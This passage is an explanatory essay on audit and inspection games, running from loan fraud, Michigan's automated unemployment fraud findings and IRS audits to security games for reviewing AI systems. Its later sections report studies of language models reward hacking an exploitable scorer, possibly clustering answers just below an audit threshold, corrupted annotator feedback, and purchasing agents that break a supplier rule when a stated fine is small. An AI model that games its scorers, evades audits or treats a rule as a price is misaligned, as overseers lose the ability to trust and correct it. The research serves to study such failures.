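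In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, a lender scores income, a credential and assets, all weighted equally, and the applicant is one point short. The applicant can raise their income or fake it, earn the credential but not forge it, and fake a statement of assets but not increase the assets themselves. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant, rejection 0, and being caught faking −1. Being caught therefore leaves the applicant 2 worse off than a successful fake, a difference the paper calls the stakes. The total cost of a fake is the cost of producing it plus the detection probability times the stakes.

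| Way to gain the missing point | Cost without audits | Total cost, 5% detection | Total cost, 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With 5 per cent detection, the applicant fakes the assets. With 40 per cent, the same applicant earns the credential.

The lender deters a fake when

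detection probability × stakes ≥ gain from faking

where the gain is the cost of the cheapest honest route minus the cost of the fake. Faking assets saves 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the lender needs a detection probability of at least 0.4/2 = 20 per cent. For income it needs 15 per cent. Detection at 40 per cent is more than the lender needs, but it cannot neglect either item. If it checks only the assets, the applicant fakes income instead.

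If honest improvement costs more than acceptance is worth, the applicant's alternative to faking is to give up. The gain from faking assets is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the required detection probability rises to 40 per cent. Audits at that level stop the fraud, but the applicant gives up instead of improving.

The scoring rule and the audits affect each other through the gain from faking. If the lender doubled the weight on assets and the applicant were still one point short, a lie half as large would close the gap. The fake would cost 0.1, and deterring it would take a 25 per cent chance of detection instead of 20 per cent. Without audits, the lender would have to cut the weight to a third of its original value to make faking assets cost as much as earning the credential. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that, when costs rise in proportion to the size of the change, the scoring rule affects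 the audit problem only through the gains it creates. The lender can therefore find the best audits for each possible scoring rule and then choose the rule with the best overall result.

Audits add the most when information is predictive, easy to fake and limited to a maximum value. Suppose 40 of 100 loan applicants would repay, and all 40 have the top score on some scale. The other 60 can easily fake that score. Without audits, the score is useless and the lender may as well reject everyone. Audits that deterred faking would let the lender identify all 40. If the scale had no maximum, the lender could manage without audits by requiring a score so high that good applicants would have to exaggerate a little, and bad applicants would have to exaggerate so much that acceptance wouldn't be worth it.

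Applicants also differ in how much they would lose if caught. If everyone gains 0.4 from faking, a 20 per cent chance of detection deters those who would lose 2 or more, but it takes a 40 per cent chance to deter someone who would lose 1. The lender may find the last few fakers too expensive to deter, so some remaining fraud does not show that its audits are failing.

Finding the best set of items to check can be computationally hard. To deter an applicant who could fake either income or assets, the lender must check both, so the value of one check depends on the others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that the problem is NP-hard when applicants can fake different combinations of items and the lender has a fixed inspection budget. A fast algorithm exists if the lender can pay for as many inspections as it likes and cares only about deterring fakes.

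### False accusations

Real audits sometimes produce false accusations against honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the rate of false accusations rises in proportion to the detection rate. More audits can improve the lender's decisions until faking stops, after which they only produce more false accusations. If audits are frequent enough and penalties severe enough, honest people stop applying.

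The lender can deter faking with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and severe ones, because applicants respond only to the product of the detection probability and the stakes. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half of them honest, and the gain from faking is 0.8. The audits flag honest applicants a tenth as often as they catch fakers. The lender loses 1 for every honest applicant it rejects, and running the audits costs it 50 times the detection probability. The harm to each wrongly accused person is half the square of the stakes, where stakes of 1 mean losing the loan with no further penalty.

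| Stakes | Detection probability | Honest applicants accused | Lender's loss | Harm to the accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 40% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 20% | 10 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 8 | 10% | 5 | 10 | 160 | 170 |

All four policies deter faking equally well. The lender's loss falls as the penalty rises, because the lender pays for fewer audits and turns away fewer good customers. The lender therefore chooses the harshest penalty the law allows and the fewest checks. A social planner, who also counts the harm to the accused, chooses stakes of 2 and checks far more often than the lender would. If the gain from faking fell to 0.4, the planner would keep the same penalty and halve the detection probability. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that both patterns hold generally for this measure of harm.

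The disagreement between the planner and the lender depends on the assumption that doubling the penalty more than doubles the harm. If the harm to each person equaled the stakes, the total harm in the table would be 40 in every row, because halving the number of people accused would offset doubling the harm to each, and the planner would agree with the lender. The assumption is plausible for people who dislike risk or have little money, for whom a large penalty may mean losing a home, but nobody has measured how harm grows with the penalty.

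If the penalty is fixed and only the number of audits can vary, the lender instead audits more than is best for society. In a simulation with 12,000 invented applicants, the best detection rate was about 80 per cent for the lender and about 75 per cent for society, because the lender ignored the harm of the additional false accusations. The model leaves out appeals, which could correct some false accusations.

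### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud. In many cases, no employee reviewed its findings before the agency imposed a penalty. MiDAS was not based on a security game, and it did more than select claims for an auditor to check.

The state later reviewed 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

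| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent of the cases. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a figure of 93 per cent from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

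In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the agency later discovered that claimants had not earned the reported wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. Employers had reported wages by the quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter could appear to have been working while claiming benefits. An audit in the model of Das and colleagues only has to establish whether a report is true, but fraud also requires intent, which a mismatch between two databases cannot prove.

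Das and colleagues suggest using software to select a limited number of claims for people to audit, instead of letting it decide who loses benefits. The Michigan figures only partly support this. Cases that went to an investigator were reversed much less often, but they may have differed in other ways, and their 44 per cent reversal rate is still very high for accusations of fraud.

Some of the people affected sued. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested through its website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been eligible, and later returned his money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the agency's notices because they went to an online account he no longer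 used. The agency charged him more than $8,000 before deciding in his favour.

The court ruled that people in this position could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The Michigan Attorney General announced final approval of a $20 million settlement in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that the settlement covers about 3,000 people. In terms of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, damages make an agency bear some of the harm of its false accusations, which gives it a reason to prefer more careful checks and milder penalties. The Michigan settlement, however, was approved more than eight years after the automated findings had ended.

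False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a penalty discourages lying only to the extent that liars are more likely than honest claimants to receive it. If 20 per cent of false claims and 15 per cent of honest ones lead to a penalty, lying raises the risk of a penalty by only five percentage points.

### What taxpayers do after an audit

Tax returns are the most studied kind of self-reported claim. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that individuals in the United States underreported their taxes by an average of $278 billion a year between 2014 and 2016, or 16.7 per cent of what they owed.

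Economists usually begin with a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. A taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing the tax rate, the penalty and the chance of an audit. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory, describes this as a choice under uncertainty by someone who dislikes risk. Suppose the tax rate is 25 per cent, and auditors who find hidden income take 50 per cent of it in tax and penalties. Hiding a dollar saves 25 cents and costs, on average, 50 cents times the probability of an audit, so the taxpayer gains on average if that probability is below 50 per cent.

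Claimants in the model of Das and colleagues all switch from lying to honesty at one threshold, because they care only about the average payoff and must choose from a short list of reports. A taxpayer who dislikes risk adjusts gradually. For example, someone with an income of 100 who values money by the logarithm of what is left after tax and penalties hides everything when the audit probability is 10 per cent, 60 when it is 40 per cent, 30 when it is 45 per cent and nothing when it is 50 per cent. The basic model does not easily explain why some people who could profit from evasion never try it. *An Evasive Topic* discusses other kinds of preferences that might explain this.

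Under the model, an audit also should not change what someone reports the following year, because the taxpayer already knew the odds. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, using records of about 380,000 self-employed Americans. For the 2014 tax year, the IRS had audited more than 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by post. The researchers reweighted the unaudited taxpayers to resemble the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the risk scores the IRS uses to choose whom to audit. They then compared how each group's reported taxes changed over time.

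The results depended on whether the audit began before or after the taxpayer had filed the next year's return.

| Type of audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | +42% ($2,500), average over two years | +21% ($1,600) |
| By post | −3% ($71) in the first year, −6% ($127) in the second | +26% ($1,294) in the first year after the audit |

Audits in person raised reported tax regardless of when they began. Audits by post raised it when they began late but slightly reduced it when they began early, and about half of them begin early. The pattern was similar for returns from 2010 to 2013.

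The IRS conducted more than 80 per cent of its audits in person in the 1990s, but by 2023 it conducted about 85 per cent by post. An audit in person costs $6,418 on average and one by post $564. At these costs, late audits by post brought in about $2.30 of extra reported tax in the following year for each dollar spent, compared with 25 cents for late audits in person. This calculation leaves out the tax that the audits themselves recovered, and the average costs include audits of people who are not self-employed. Even so, it suggests that the timing of an audit by post can matter as much as the choice between auditing by post and in person.

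Beer and colleagues could not explain why early audits by post had the opposite effect. The effect came mainly from people who reported no taxable income and those who earned more than $70,000, and differences in the issues under audit did not account for it. One possible explanation is the bomb-crater effect, in which people believe a second audit is unlikely to come soon after the first, just as soldiers might shelter in a fresh crater. Laboratory experiments have produced the bomb-crater effect, but it would not by itself explain why late audits by post worked so well.

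Many taxpayers do not seem to notice that they have been audited. In a survey of people the IRS had audited, most of those audited in person acknowledged it, while most of those audited by post said they had never been audited. About 40 per cent of people notified of a postal audit never reply. An agency that counts these letters as audits may therefore believe it has announced a much higher audit probability than taxpayers perceive.

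The study compared similar taxpayers but did not choose them at random, so hidden differences could still affect the results. It also measured only how people behaved after their own audits. In the models of Das and colleagues and of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, audits work mainly by deterring people who are never audited. The 42 per cent increase among audited taxpayers does not measure how many others reported honestly because they feared an audit.

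## Allocating reviewers to check AI systems

AI developers also have too few reviewers to examine more than a small share of a language model's training data and its answers, which can be on almost any subject. Kim and colleagues propose using security games to plan these checks, in the same paper that credits the games with saving over $100 million. Their proposal is a research agenda with no experiments, and it covers three stages in the life of a model.

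| Stage | Attacker | Target | What the defender allocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Annotators who corrupt feedback | Pieces of feedback | Audits of the feedback |
| Before release | People who exploit lightly tested areas, or chance | Task domains, such as coding, medicine and law | Human experts and weaker models, as reviewers |
| In use | People who write malicious prompts, or chance | Tasks | Models that differ in ability and cost |

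Developers train models partly on the judgements of annotators, who compare two answers and mark the better one. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of these comparisons noticeably changed a model's answers. Filters that remove suspicious data encourage attackers to design samples that just pass. Random audits are harder to avoid, and the developer can aim them at the comparisons that influence the model most. The developer commits to the audit policy before the annotator acts, as the hospital did in the audit game.

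Before an AI system is released, the defender uses the game to decide how much time reviewers spend trying to provoke failures in each domain. Errors in coding may be frequent but fairly harmless, while errors in medicine may be rarer but far more harmful. After release, the models themselves take the place of the guards, and the defender has to decide which tasks get the most capable ones, because they are too expensive to use for everything.

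The best way to allocate reviewers can depend on whether failures arise by chance or an attacker chooses where they occur. Suppose a review team divides its time between medicine and coding, and its chance of catching a failure in either domain equals the share of time it spends there. A missed failure causes a loss of 30 in medicine and 10 in coding, and a caught failure causes none. Against an attacker who picks the weaker domain, the team should spend three-quarters of its time on medicine, which gives an expected loss of 7.5 in either domain. If failures instead arise by chance, with nine in ten of them in coding, the team should spend all its time on coding, which lowers the average loss to 3. But an attacker who noticed this would target medicine and cause a loss of 30.

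Kim and colleagues name several difficulties. The payoffs are unknown, because the value of auditing a comparison depends on how much a corrupted one would change the trained model. That effect is hard to estimate when labels are noisy, annotators collude and the dataset keeps changing. The targets are also open-ended. Los Angeles airport has a fixed list of terminals, but nobody can list everything a language model might do, and some failures appear only when several models interact. Finally, attackers learn only part of the audit policy, for example by noticing whose work gets rechecked. Kim and colleagues treat full knowledge as a cautious assumption, and leave open what a defender could guarantee against an attacker who knows less.

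### The solver-auditor game

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a game in which the violator and the inspector are both language models in training. The violator, called the solver, produces an answer that may be good or bad, and the inspector, called the auditor, may audit it. The people who train the models set the rewards for both, so they control the penalty, as the hospital does.

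Let g be the probability that the solver's answer is good and c the probability of an audit. The solver gets the same reward for a good answer as for a bad one that escapes audit, and loses x if an audit finds a bad answer. A bad answer also brings a bonus, T, because ordinary training can favour answers that sound convincing over answers that are right. A bad answer is therefore worth T − cx more than a good one, and the two are equally valuable when

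c = T / x

The auditor gains K for catching a bad answer, loses F for auditing a good one, and pays A for every audit. An audit is worth (1 − g)K − gF − A on average, which is zero when

g = (K − A) / (K + F)

These are the equilibrium probabilities. The next table sets T, A and F at 1.

| Solver's penalty, x | Auditor's reward for a catch, K | Audit probability | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
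| 2 | 4 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 60% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 9 | 50% | 80% |

A larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing but leaves the share of good answers at 60 per cent. A larger reward for the auditor raises that share to 80 per cent. This is the paradox of penalties from the inspection game, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

Good answers with no audits would be ideal, but that is not an equilibrium, because bad answers earn more reward once audits stop. Training may not settle at the mixed equilibrium either. The models change gradually in response to each other, so their behaviour can cycle, as crime and inspection do in Ishikawa and Fontanari's large populations. The bonus for bad answers may also change during training. Agarwal and colleagues therefore vary the rewards over time to keep the models near a good outcome that no fixed rewards would sustain.

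### An experiment with programming problems

In the experiment, the solver and the auditor both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model for writing code. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a program or abstained. The auditor saw the problem and the program, and either abstained or wrote one test that a faulty program should fail. A separate set of tests determined whether the program was correct.

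Training used 3,609 problems and ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 updates to the solver and then 75 to the auditor. Before each round, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, such as one that penalised missed bugs more heavily. After the round, it scored the solver and auditor together on other problems, giving 1 for a correct program with no false alarm, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor caught, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug. To choose a set of rewards, the controller took each set's running average score, added random noise that was larger for sets it had tried less, and picked the highest total.

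Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with three baselines, using one training run for each:

- a solver trained alone for the same total number of updates, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else;
- both models trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1;
- both models trained with the default set of rewards, on which the controller's other seven sets were variations.

They counted a wrong program as a hallucination, since the solver could have abstained. On 200 problems held back from training, the hallucination rate fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent of all attempts and abstentions. The baselines ended at 62.2, 60.8 and 59.8 per cent, in the order listed. The reported 52 per cent reduction is relative to 59.8, the lowest of the three. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.75 per cent, compared with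 84 per cent for the fixed rewards of 0 or 1, which gives the 32 per cent reduction.

The solver achieved this mainly by abstaining. When the researchers forced it to attempt every problem, it failed on 58 per cent of the held-back problems and 85 per cent of those from LiveCodeBench, similar to the original model's hallucination rates. On the held-back set, it mostly abstained on problems it would have got wrong, as 86 per cent of its forced answers to those problems were incorrect.

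Knowing when to abstain is useful, but on LiveCodeBench the solver got fewer problems right than the one trained with rewards of 0 or 1, and the solver and auditor together scored lower on the researchers' own scale than the original model. This is partly due to the scale, on which a program that is certain to be wrong scores more on average than an abstention if the auditor catches over 73 per cent of such programs.

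A solver can also easily achieve a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. In a further test, the researchers trained a solver alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It abstained 97.5 per cent of the time and hallucinated 1 per cent.

The baselines were weak comparisons in this respect. Two of them neither penalised wrong programs nor rewarded abstention, so the solver had no reason to abstain. The default rewards did both, but the penalty applied only if the auditor caught the error, and by round 46 the auditor was abstaining 99.7 per cent of the time. An undetected wrong program earned the solver 0.1, the same as an abstention.

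Agarwal and colleagues explain the auditor's collapse with their theory, in which audits stop being worthwhile once good answers become common. But about 60 per cent of the solver's answers to the held-back problems were still wrong at the end of that run, so an auditor that could reliably find bugs would still have found many. The difficulty of writing a valid test may have mattered more, because the auditor received a penalty of 2 for an invalid test and none for ignoring a bug.

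It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. It used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, which is close to an even rotation, and its final estimates of their value were almost equal, from 0.260 to 0.278. None of the baselines rotated the rewards at random.

### Commitment and punishment during training

Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" narrowly, to mean that training with a reward makes a behaviour more likely. Unlike the violator in a security game, a model in training need not have information about the audit rate or calculate whether a violation is worthwhile. The training program scores a sample of the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty is one of those scores, and the audit rate affects training only by changing how often penalties occur.

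This makes it easy for a developer to commit to an audit rate by writing it into the training program, which will keep auditing no matter how rarely it finds anything. A larger penalty then allows fewer audits, as it does for any inspector who can commit. The auditor in the experiment could not commit this way because its own behaviour was learned in training.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which they did not test. A separate judge would review every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the others, so the solver would face some risk even if the auditor flagged nothing. In that case, with a random share of 10 per cent, the penalty would have to be more than 10 times the bonus for bad answers to deter them. If the judge condemned 90 per cent of bad answers and 10 per cent of good ones, the threshold would rise to 12.5 times the bonus.

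But rare audits with large penalties may not work in training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to earn high scores from an automatic scorer that it could exploit. In some runs, more accurate scorers audited a random share of the answers, corrected the scores and fined answers that the first scorer had greatly overrated. The researchers varied the audit probability and adjusted the fine rate so that the two always multiplied to 1.

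They then asked other models to compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training. Without audits, the trained model won 66.6 per cent of the comparisons. It won 67.2 per cent with a 2 per cent audit probability and a fine rate of 50, and 71.4 per cent with a 20 per cent probability and a fine rate of 5. The average penalty is the same in the last two cases, so the win rates would also be the same if only that average mattered.

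Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. Each training step used 512 answers, so a 2 per cent audit covered about ten, and a few very large fines dominated each adjustment to the model. More audits also give the model more accurate scores to learn from. To test this effect separately, the researchers audited 5 per cent of answers without imposing fines, which raised the win rate by only 1.4 percentage points. They did not repeat the test at 20 per cent, where the better scores would have had more effect.

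Penalties can also be too small. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that a monitor's penalties suppressed cheating better when they were large relative to the other rewards.

Weak evidence suggests that a model in training can adapt to a predictable audit rule, as an attacker would. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, the program audited an answer whenever two scorers disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. The number of answers just below that threshold was 3.7 per cent higher than expected, compared with 0.1 per cent under random audits, though the difference could be due to chance.

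### Audits and penalties after training

After training, an audit can affect a model's behaviour only if the developer retrains the model or information about the audit reaches the model as text. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under a rule that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one.

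When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34 per cent of the time. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it always complied again. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash always complied in the first two cases. Some models therefore respond to a stated audit rate much as Becker's offenders would, while others follow the rule however likely an audit is.

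Okamoto and colleagues conclude that a small fine can turn a prohibition into a price. The extra sentence may instead have revealed how weak the enforcement was, which the original instructions had left open. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials. Because the company would have paid the fine, the experiment shows how the models weigh a user's costs, not how they respond to being punished themselves.

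In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) placed agents running on a Grok model in a simulated town and sanctioned them for crimes such as theft and arson. In one of their studies, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But a single agent, whose prompt pushed it towards conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and its prompt stayed the same after each one.

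Experiments with public goods games, in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another, suggest the same thing. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish lowered the models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it had raised people's by about 12. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment.

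Kim and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by applying security games with the people around a model, rather than the model itself, as the attackers. A corrupt annotator can find out from colleagues whose work gets rechecked, and can lose their job if an audit exposes the fraud.
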